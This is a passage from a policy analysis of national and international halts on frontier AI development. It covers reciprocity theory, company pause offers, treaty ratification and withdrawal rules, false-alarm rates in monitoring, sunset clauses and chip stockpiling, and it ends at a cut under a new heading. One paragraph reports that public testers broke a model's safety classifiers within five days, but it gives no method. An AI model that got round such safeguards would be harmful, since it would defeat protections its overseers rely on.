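The idea behind the matching deadline dates from the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a series of small conciliatory steps and invite the other to reply in kind. The first side would carry out each step on schedule without demanding a promise first, and would choose steps the other could check. It would continue for a while even without a reply, and take larger steps once it got one. Throughout, it would keep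 enough weapons to deter an attack and respond in proportion to any attempt to exploit its restraint.

A country that halts first can reassure a rival that would also like to stop, but it does little to persuade one that wants to continue. The clearest success came on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, with no treaty. He had tried much the same method in 1985–87, when he halted Soviet nuclear testing, but the Reagan administration never stopped its own tests. The difference seems to be that in 1991 both governments already wanted to be rid of the weapons.

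The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied reciprocity more formally in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit computer programs to two tournaments, where the programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, both players got three points if they cooperated and one point if neither did. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got five. A program called tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both tournaments.

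A government with a conditional-start halt follows a version of tit for tat that starts by refusing to cooperate and waits for the other side to go first. Two such players never cooperate, although each would have kept to a deal. If one of them switches to ordinary tit for tat, which starts by cooperating, the two take turns exploiting each other. If one instead starts by cooperating and retaliates only after two refusals in a row, both cooperate from the second round onwards. This is the best theoretical argument for a matching deadline, which gives a suspicious rival time to see the halt and respond.

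The argument for reciprocity weakens as superintelligence gets closer. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit for tat deters cheating only if there is at least a two-in-three chance of another round. A government that expects to win permanently in this round has no reason to care about the next. Reciprocity is therefore most likely to work while the stakes of each step are still small, and frequent reviews help by shortening the rounds.

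How long the deadline should be depends partly on the size of the country's lead. A country that halts with a seven-month lead and sets a six-month deadline will have about one month of its lead left if the rival keeps up the leader's earlier pace, and about four months if the rival moves half as fast. The rival also has a reason to wait until the last day to match the halt. The country could lose less of its lead by halting only its largest training runs at first and stopping more once the rival responds.

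Each time Gorbachev extended his nuclear test halt, he showed Washington that it could keep testing without ending Soviet restraint. But a rigid deadline, such as a sunset clause, could end a national AI halt when a deal is close. One compromise would be to allow a single extension, and only if negotiators have a mandate to agree on limits and are working from a joint draft.

### When each side waits

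When two countries each promise to halt if the other does, they can keep their promises by both halting or by both carrying on. Lawyers solve this by making each promise depend on the other side's promise instead of its conduct. Each government deposits a signed commitment with a third party, and all the commitments take effect on the same day, so no government has to go first.

That solves the problem of timing but not of distrust. After Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea because the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Chinese state media called the proposal a ploy to delay China's development, and they had some reason for suspicion because Amodei also wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Osgood's method depends on the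 other side seeing a step as conciliatory, which is much harder when the step comes with a new restriction.

China has also set conditions, often asking the United States to ease chip export controls before it would talk about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government said this might be changing, because Chinese companies had released impressive models since April and no longer felt so far behind. If so, talks could become easier as the American lead shrinks, but the United States would also have less of a lead to trade for a treaty.

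AI companies are also waiting for each other. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among the companies that progress might soon have to slow. That month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to stop in the meantime.

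### What Anthropic and OpenAI have offered

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic made the most explicit offer of a conditional pause. Its *When AI builds itself* says that if the world had systems for verifying a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Those systems would have to show that developers worldwide had stopped or slowed, and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. A meaningful pause would also need several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.

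Anthropic is stating what it expects to do, but it gives no date and doesn't list the companies that would have to join. It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its offer specifies none of these. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) calls the company's willingness to take part vague, and notes that Anthropic released two new models five days later. The releases did not break the offer, because nobody else had paused, but a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the offer had changed nothing so far.

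OpenAI has not made an equivalent promise. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company's 8 June plan, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. They do not say that OpenAI would pause if its competitors did. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard when continuing posed an unacceptable safety risk. That commitment depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what is unacceptable, not on what competitors do. Lehane also wants governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop.

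Amodei (2026) then tried something closer to Osgood's method, setting out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access.

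One company moved first on bringing in evaluators and its main competitor followed within hours, but this step was easy because evaluators can work inside a company without slowing it down. Limits on the pace of development would be a much bigger sacrifice, and a month later The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* still described how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on them. Evaluators do at least make later steps easier to verify.

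Competition law may also hinder a joint pause, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. An article in Lawfare argued that real and perceived uncertainty about the law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver for this reason. Without one, companies that are all willing to pause together might still be afraid to sign an agreement.

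None of this amounts to support for a halt. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing does not mean halting model training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This position is hard to reconcile with the expectation, expressed in June, of a temporary pause. A government should not assume that either company would support a national halt, even if China had matched it.

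### A treaty that depends on danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty's condition is how dangerous AI has become, not what other countries do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a compute threshold above which developers would need rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the developers' models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

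A sceptical government might sign such a treaty more readily than a ban, because it would expect the institutes never to order a pause. This could help with the hardest obstacle to talks, a rival that doesn't believe in the danger. But the institutes would have to decide whether to order a pause when the models were most valuable, using tests that might miss the danger. And if the talks failed, the institutes would have no authority to make anyone pause.

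Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work and other developers should pause related work until they have adequate precautions in place. The supporter of a pause in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests a similar arrangement for governments, in which the United States and China agree in advance on a red line that would start a pause and on the safeguards required to end it.

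A country could pass a law that starts a halt only if evaluators find AI dangerous and a rival agrees to stop too, but each extra condition makes the halt less likely to begin. If evaluators had a 50% chance of recognizing the danger in time, and there were an independent 50% chance that the rival had agreed to stop, the halt would have only a 25% chance of beginning in time.

### Entry-into-force rules

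A treaty's entry-into-force rule is also a reciprocity condition, because no country has to obey the treaty until enough others have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has one of the strictest such rules, requiring ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final negotiations in 1996. By late 2025, nine of these ratifications were still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, Russia had withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had never signed.

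The rule protects each country from having to give up tests while a nuclear rival continues them, but it also gives every state on the list a veto. Even if each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10%. Naming a state can also antagonize it. India objected to the rule in 1996 as an attempt to force it into the treaty, and blocked the negotiating conference from adopting the text.

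Lower thresholds let a treaty take effect sooner, but they may leave out the countries that matter. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and it entered into force within two years of opening for signature, but China and France did not join until 1992. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any 50 states and entered into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members.

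Climate treaties have instead used a share of emissions as the threshold for taking effect. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties responsible for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and reached that in less than a year. A similar threshold based on AI computing power would work badly for a halt. If the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, as Parrack estimates, it holds 90% of the two countries' combined total, and a treaty that required 80% of that total could take effect without China.

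An AI treaty should therefore take effect once a few named countries ratify it, and let the rest join later. If those countries were the United States, China and the Netherlands, each with the same 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all three doing so would be 86%. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China would not accept a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state, so negotiators would need another arrangement, perhaps like the one under which Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

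Countries can get some of a treaty's benefits earlier through provisional application, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. They agree to apply all or part of the treaty before it enters into force. Countries applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the mid-1990s. Provisional application could help an AI treaty avoid much of a delay like START's. It is a weaker promise than ratification, because a signatory can usually end it by announcing that it does not intend to join. It also requires a finished text, so it cannot help if talks never start or stall over inspections.

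### How often an alarm would be wrong

A continuing condition protects a country from halting alone after a rival cheats, provided someone can detect the cheating. Suppose the law ends the halt automatically whenever monitors raise an alarm. Suppose also, for illustration, that the rival cheats in 5% of years, and that monitors catch 80% of cheating and raise a false alarm in 10% of honest years.

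In 1,000 such years, the rival would cheat in 50, and the monitors would catch it in 40 of those. The monitors would also raise 95 false alarms in the 950 honest years, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be true. Even if the rival were honest for ten years in a row, the monitors would have a 65% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

One false alarm could then end both halts. A country that believed the alarm would resume development, which would give a rival that had kept its halt a real reason to resume too. Axelrod's tournaments had a similar problem, because two tit-for-tat players can keep punishing each other after a single misread move.

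The share of true alarms depends heavily on how often the rival cheats. If it cheated in 20% of years, two-thirds of the alarms would be true. Officials who already distrust the rival will therefore be much more likely to believe the same alarm than those who don't. Better monitoring would help, but Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, so monitors may catch less cheating than the example assumes. If they caught only 40% of it, and the rival cheated as often as in the original example, just 17% of alarms would be true.

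Even if the chance that the rival is cheating is only 30%, resuming at once makes sense if waiting while the rival cheats would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as ending a working halt by mistake. A consultation period reduces the harm from waiting by keeping the wait short. A country with a seven-month lead would lose at most about a seventh of it during a 30-day consultation, assuming the rival moves no faster than the leader did. The rival could use that month to explain itself or admit inspectors. If both countries were within weeks of superintelligence, though, even 30 days could be too long.

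Independent findings help more. If the law required alarms from two separate sets of monitors, each with the error rates above, about 77% of the double alarms would be true. But the two sets would together confirm only 64% of cheating, down from 80% for one set. The improvement also depends on the two sets making different mistakes. Two agencies that relied on the same estimate of a data centre's electricity use could easily make the same mistake.

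The response can also come in stages. After the first alarm, the country could demand an inspection and prepare its own developers to restart. If the rival refused the inspection, the country could allow training runs as large as the one it suspected. It would end its halt completely only after confirming a serious breach. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found support for some leniency in a tournament where moves sometimes went wrong by accident, as tit for tat did better when it left about 10% of the other player's refusals to cooperate unpunished.

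### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained the best-known automatic clause in recent arms control, the "snapback". The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions under the deal, but Resolution 2231 let any participant trigger their return by reporting "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

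Britain, France and Germany sent the notice on 28 August 2025. Their right to use the clause was due to expire on 18 October, which gave them a reason to act. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and reopened talks with the United States. The parties did not reach a deal, and only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions returned a month after the notice.

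The clause worked as its drafters intended, but under favorable conditions. Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits since 2019, the year after the United States left, so nobody had to rely on doubtful evidence of a violation. Even then, the sanctions did not restore compliance. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognize them, and Iran said that its recent agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency on resuming inspections no longer applied.

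Countries had also disagreed over who could use the clause. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, and most Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal. An AI agreement should settle in advance whether a country in breach can accuse another.

Automatic resumption of AI development would be harder to reverse than sanctions, which the Security Council can lift again. Governments cannot make researchers forget what they learned during a few months of renewed work, and they may never find every copy of a new model. This is a reason to keep the halt in force during the consultation period and to end it only on an independent finding. The Iranian clause is still a useful lesson about vetoes, because if the accused country could block the finding, the other would have to choose between halting alone and breaking the agreement. The agreement could prevent this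 by allowing a limited restart if the independent body had not ruled by the end of the period.

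## Expiry dates, reviews and conditions for lifting a halt

A halt can reach deadlock even if every country keeps its promises. Its members may never agree on what would make further development safe, or a government may be maintaining its own halt while treaty talks drag on. What happens then depends on the law or treaty's terms for ending the halt. The main options are a sunset clause, a review conference and a condition for relaxing the halt, and each helps with a different kind of deadlock.

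A sunset clause reassures a government that fears being locked into a halt. But because the halt lapses unless someone renews it, deadlock favours those who want to resume development.

A review conference is a regular meeting where members examine how an agreement is working. It helps when talks have lapsed or the limits are out of date, because it brings governments back to negotiations without putting the halt in doubt, since the halt continues even if the conference decides nothing.

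A relaxation condition is a stated condition that loosens or lifts the limits on AI development once it is met. It helps when governments agree on halting but have not said what they are waiting for. The wrong condition can keep a halt in place forever or end it too soon. For example, the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end once a new regulator had rules and review processes in place. Meeting that condition would show that the regulator is ready, but not necessarily that AI is safer.

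### Seven ways to end a halt

Finke surveyed nine arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies an achievement that would end it. Their drafters mostly addressed early withdrawal by members. An AI halt also needs conditions for ending it, because many of its supporters expect development to resume one day.

Finke assumes a compute threshold like MIRI's, in an agreement between China and the members of NATO. In this scenario, a few countries outside the agreement have some ability to develop advanced AI. Members cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also assumes that members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from developing it. These assumptions are pessimistic about enforcement but optimistic about motives, since neither Washington nor Beijing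 showed that much fear in the 2026 talks.

Finke judges conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even though companies will spend heavily to satisfy its wording. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether members have met it. A condition preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties successfully used something similar. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Governments less afraid of AI would presumably care more about the last three.

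| Condition | How the halt ends or loosens | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All members consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | It expires unless members extend it | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A member withdraws and gives its reasons | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Existing AI causes little harm | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
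| Global AI project | Members create a joint, supervised developer | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Research and society become ready for stronger AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | Members agree on conditions during a first phase | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition for lifting a halt that gets a high grade for accuracy, but it is harder to verify than a fixed time limit. Everyone can see when five years have passed, though a time limit doesn't measure whether AI has become safer.

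The medium accuracy grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A country that wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents itself. Even a few years without incidents from existing models would be weak evidence about much more capable ones, as Finke acknowledges.

A global project would let members share control of development, but if lifting the halt required a particular country to join, that country could prolong the halt for everyone else by staying out.

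Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. Members could appoint an expert council to compare the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or weigh unemployment against extinction differently, and they would be reluctant to let it decide for them.

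The council could instead judge narrower achievements. Finke's examples include mathematical proof that an AI system meets safety requirements, a complete account of the concepts inside a model that explain its output, and safeguards that withstand determined attempts to misuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows why safeguards are hard to judge. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on every test question. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A halt lifted after the first test would have ended too early, so a condition based on safeguards should include a long period in which the public can try to break them.

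### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If members accepted them, the organization would judge when they had been met, and the compute threshold would rise in steps. If members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A member could also leave early on four months' notice.

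The model for this is the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to research without binding limits on emissions, and two years later they adopted specific limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order for AI, with limits first and research into the right conditions afterwards, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

The recommendation is unclear about what happens if members agree on neither conditions nor an extension. The agreement is meant to last five years, so it would presumably lapse. A member that wanted to resume development could therefore reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse.

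The number of members makes this worse. NATO has 32 members, so adding China would make 33 governments. If an extension required all of them to agree, and each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, it would pass only about 18% of the time. Finke suggests letting a named subset of members decide for the rest. If that subset were the United States and China, the extension would pass about 90% of the time, although either country could still end the halt by refusing.

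### MIRI's open-ended agreement

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Its governing council, initially the United States and China, would hold a review conference every three years and invite all members. Only the council could amend the agreement, and both countries would have to consent.

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the limits: an alignment research field that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Leaders might also want solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions appear in the commentary but not in the draft articles, so neither country would have to agree to lift the limits even if members met all of them.

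The need for consensus protects the halt from short-term pressure to weaken it, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. Once the 30 days allowed for an emergency change have passed, either country can veto a lower compute threshold. A government that wanted to loosen the halt could block every reduction and let efficiency gains weaken the limit. MIRI's ban on research into more efficient training would slow this, though probably not stop it.

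Three years between reviews may also be too long, because MIRI's estimate implies a 27-fold gain in efficiency over that time. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter, and the technical body would follow progress between reviews.

### What research on treaties says about fixed terms

Treaties with an end date are common. *The Continent of International Law*, a book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. The typical agreement has a limited duration, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones. Her 2005 paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that governments use limited terms more when they are less certain what an agreement will bring and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are costly. *Uncertainty, Context, and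 the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also matter.

Governments considering an AI halt do not know how dangerous more capable AI will be, how much they would lose by waiting, or who would be ahead when development resumed. A fixed term limits the harm if they misjudge any of these, so a government that would never sign a permanent ban may agree to a temporary halt.

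A fixed term may also make talks faster, which would be valuable if superintelligence could arrive within a few years. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with an otherwise short expected life. When an agreement may last forever, negotiators have more reason to hold out for a better deal. But part of the difference may be because governments choose short terms for easier subjects. START had a fixed term of 15 years and still took nine years to negotiate.

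A fixed term also lets governments learn how an agreement works before they commit for longer. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) uses "noise" to mean variation in results that the agreement did not cause, and argues that the more noise there is, the less renegotiation is worth. The results of an AI halt would be very noisy. If five years passed without a catastrophe, supporters would credit the halt and opponents would say there had never been any danger. Governments would learn more from the progress of alignment research, which is a reason to spend the term setting and testing specific conditions for lifting the halt.

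### A fixed end or an open one

The main objection to a fixed end date is that it rewards waiting. A company that expects the halt to lapse has little reason to move its staff to other work, and a government that wants to resume has little reason to help write the conditions for relaxing it. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that governments will agree on a successor treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in early 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

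Five years may also be too short. Some people think it would be plenty because AI could do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may not solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build. A halt on training would also stop researchers from building those more capable systems. Anyone who expects alignment to take decades will think a five-year term only delays the race.

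An open-ended halt has the opposite problems. A government unconvinced of the danger may refuse to sign, leaving no halt at all. If it does sign, the halt may outlast its purpose. If researchers solved alignment, each further year of the halt would delay new medicines and other benefits. But a country that expected to lose the AI race once the halt ended would still have a reason to insist that the problem was unsolved.

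The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons offers a compromise. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately. In 1995, members extended it indefinitely in return for promises of stronger reviews and progress on disarmament. Some countries without nuclear weapons have since complained that they gave up their leverage for too little.

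An AI agreement could similarly require members to choose, after five years, between accepting relaxation conditions and extending the halt for another fixed period. If they could not agree, the halt would continue for a year and they would have to meet again. Deadlock would not end the halt, and no government would have to promise at the start to halt forever. A powerful member could still withdraw, so this arrangement would handle reluctance and delay better than determined opposition.

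If a country halting alone can sustain the halt for only a year or two, an indefinite law would commit it to more than it can deliver. A one-year sunset clause would make the legislature consider, with current evidence on the country's lead, whether the halt was still worthwhile. Supporters would have to win that vote every year, but the law might be easier to pass in the first place.

### Capacity stored up during the halt

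On 1 January 1937, the day after the limits in the Washington and London naval treaties lapsed, British shipyards began building two new battleships. Britain had designed and ordered them while the limits were still in force. Finke warns that AI developers confident that a halt would expire could use its last years to prepare in the same way.

AI companies might have far more chips when a halt ends. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through a five-year halt, quarterly sales would be about 98 times larger at the end, and the total computing power of all chips in use would grow by about as much. If the halt stopped only training, companies could then jump to much larger models without having tested the sizes in between.

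Growth would probably slow during a halt, because companies would no longer need chips for large training runs, though they would still buy chips to run existing models. Epoch AI also notes that sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed once. The table shows the effects of different limits. Every row assumes that a developer keeps the same share of the total and can spread its training over more chips without losing efficiency. All rows except the last also assume that no chips wear out.

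| Chips during a five-year halt | Total computing power at expiry | Time to repeat a 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 98 times the starting level | 1 day |
| No limit, sales grow 1.5-fold a year | 16 times | 6 days |
| Sales stay at the starting level | 5.6 times | 18 days |
| Replacement of old chips plus 10% growth a year | 1.6 times | 62 days |

The last column also matters before the halt expires. Breakout time is the time a country would need to build prohibited AI once it decided to. If a large training run took a day, a country could finish one before inspectors agreed that something was wrong. Unlimited chip production would therefore weaken an open-ended halt as well as one with an expiry date.

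Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the chip supply chain and decommissioning existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against this because chips have many safe uses and they think inspectors can monitor them. Their draft instead allows the council to cap annual production, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The last row of the table is one version of such a cap, and the council should probably impose it from the start. But chipmakers would fight it harder than a ban on training, because if chips last about five years, yearly sales, measured by computing power, would average about a third of their starting level.

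A cap would also have to count computing power rather than chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because newer chips were more powerful. MIRI's ban on research into better AI chips would eventually reduce this difference.

A limit on chips could backfire on a country that halts alone. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China. Even with that advantage, if the United States froze its total while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, it would lose its lead in about two years and five months. A country halting alone would do better to limit its chips only if its rival adopts similar limits.

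Chip limits also do not stop developers from collecting data, planning experiments or securing electricity supplies. To reduce the jump that remains, members could raise the compute threshold in stages after the halt's main term ended. If the limit rose tenfold a year from 10^24 FLOP, it would take three years to reach 10^27. Evaluators could study each generation of models before developers started the next. Finke envisages gradual increases when members have agreed on conditions, but if the agreement lapses before they have done so, the whole limit disappears at once. A treaty should require gradual increases in both cases.

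### Who decides that it is safe to resume

In March 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, asked supporters of a pause what standard a US–China agreement would have to meet before development could resume, who would decide whether it had been met, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprinted his list of questions.

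Supporters have proposed tests for when to lift a halt, but most are hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2025) presents a statement that would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement sets no numerical threshold for either condition. A treaty would have to specify which scientists count and how many must agree. Public support would be especially hard to verify in China, where people cannot campaign freely against government policy.

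A usable measure would have to combine results that both countries could check. It might require that two teams working separately predict how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations, that its safeguards withstand a year of public attempts to break them, and that inspectors can detect unauthorized copies. None of these would prove that superintelligence was safe, so they would be better grounds for allowing one larger training run than for lifting every limit.

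Finke and MIRI differ on who should decide when to lift a halt. Under Finke's plan, governments would agree on the conditions and an organization would judge whether members had met them. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would decide both. An independent organization is less likely to confuse safety with national advantage, but both countries may distrust its judgement with so much at stake.

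Finke postpones the choice of conditions for lifting the halt so that governments can learn from its first years. But by then each government will have a better idea of which conditions would suit its own companies. Agreement might be easier at the start, when nobody knows who will benefit. It would be sensible to fix the main tests and the voting rule in the original treaty, and set the pass marks when researchers know more.

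If the two countries still disagreed about whether it was safe to resume, MIRI's rule would keep the halt in place. That is the safer default, because governments can end a halt later but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. But if the country that wanted to resume had no other option, it might withdraw. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body authorize particular training runs above the threshold, under supervision and subject to either country's veto. The two governments could use this exception to test their disagreement. They could write down which results would count for and against going further, then allow one slightly larger model in a jointly monitored facility and have both countries' experts examine it.

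Ball also asked whether a US–China agreement would require controls on investment abroad, or even the cancellation of researchers' passports, to stop AI development from moving to other countries. Ball pointed out that such measures are common in autocracies, and asked whether the agreement should therefore be global. Wider membership would reduce the need for these measures, because developers would have fewer countries to move to. Any restrictions that remained should have their own short sunset clauses, even if the halt did not. A legislature could then let the travel restrictions lapse without allowing companies to resume training.

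## Withdrawal from a halt agreement

A government that wants to resume AI development but cannot persuade the other members to lift the limits can leave the agreement. A quick and easy exit would let it prepare quietly and be well ahead before the others react. But if leaving is slow and difficult, a member with a good reason to go may still be holding back its developers months after a country outside the agreement has started training. Scher and colleagues propose different withdrawal terms from Finke because they worry more about the first danger, while Finke worries more about the second.

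### What the law of treaties allows

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law, which applies to every state.

Article 54 gives a country two ordinary ways to leave: on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if every member consents. The second is little use to a country that wants to leave against the others' wishes, but members could use it to end a halt they all thought unnecessary.

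Under Article 56, members may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal terms unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A country that leaves under either exception must give at least 12 months' notice. Omitting withdrawal terms from an AI agreement might therefore not prevent countries from leaving, because a government could argue that arms control treaties by nature allow withdrawal.

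A member that discovers a secret superintelligence project in another member's territory has a faster remedy under Article 60, which covers material breaches, including violations of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured country may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger one, the other members can terminate it only by unanimous agreement, but any of them may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one in which a breach by one member radically changes the position of all, a description that a superintelligence halt fits about as well as any treaty could.

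Under Article 65, a country that wants to suspend the agreement must still tell the others what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months for objections, except "in cases of special urgency". Under Article 45, it can lose the right to suspend if it knows of a breach and acts as though it accepts the situation. Governments should therefore protest against breaches promptly, even ones they don't yet want to act on. The country alleging a breach also makes the first judgement about whether one occurred, so it could suspend the halt over a false alarm.

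Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change radically transforms what they still have to do, and they did not foresee it. Finke thinks the most likely case for AI is a non-party gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members, but everyone who drafts these agreements foresees that. In 1997 Hungary argued before the International Court of Justice that advances in environmental knowledge had released it from a treaty to build dams on the Danube, and the court replied that such advances were not completely unforeseen. A government that cited advances in AI would probably get the same answer.

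### The "supreme interests" clause

Because the general rules are so restrictive, most arms control treaties since the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 have included nearly the same withdrawal clause. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". Each government decides for itself whether such events have happened, and no court or council can overrule it.

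The clause does require notice and an explanation. Article X in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets a notice period of three months, which Finke's survey incorrectly gives as six. The leaving country must notify the other members and the UN Security Council, and describe the events it considers extraordinary. Two treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union require six months' notice and a similar statement: the ABM Treaty (1972), which limited defences against long-range missiles, and the treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles, whose text appears in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

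MIRI's draft uses the same clause but leaves out the statement of reasons, so a withdrawing country need only notify the agreement's technical body. Negotiators should restore the requirement to give reasons. If a country says it is leaving because of a data centre in a non-party, the other members at least know which problem to solve to keep that country in the agreement.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* notes that the president could determine that extraordinary events had occurred, and give notice, without consulting Congress. A new U.S. president could therefore begin to leave a halt agreement on the first day in office. A long notice period offers some protection, because Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a country cancel its notice at any time before it takes effect. If the period were 12 months, a withdrawal announced in the last year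 of a presidency would take effect under the next president, who could cancel it. If it were four months, the next president could cancel only a withdrawal announced in the last four months.

A national halt law would stay in force after a country left the treaty. If Congress had passed one before the treaty, American developers would remain bound by it until Congress changed it, even though the United States no longer had an international duty to restrain them.

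### MIRI's Article XV

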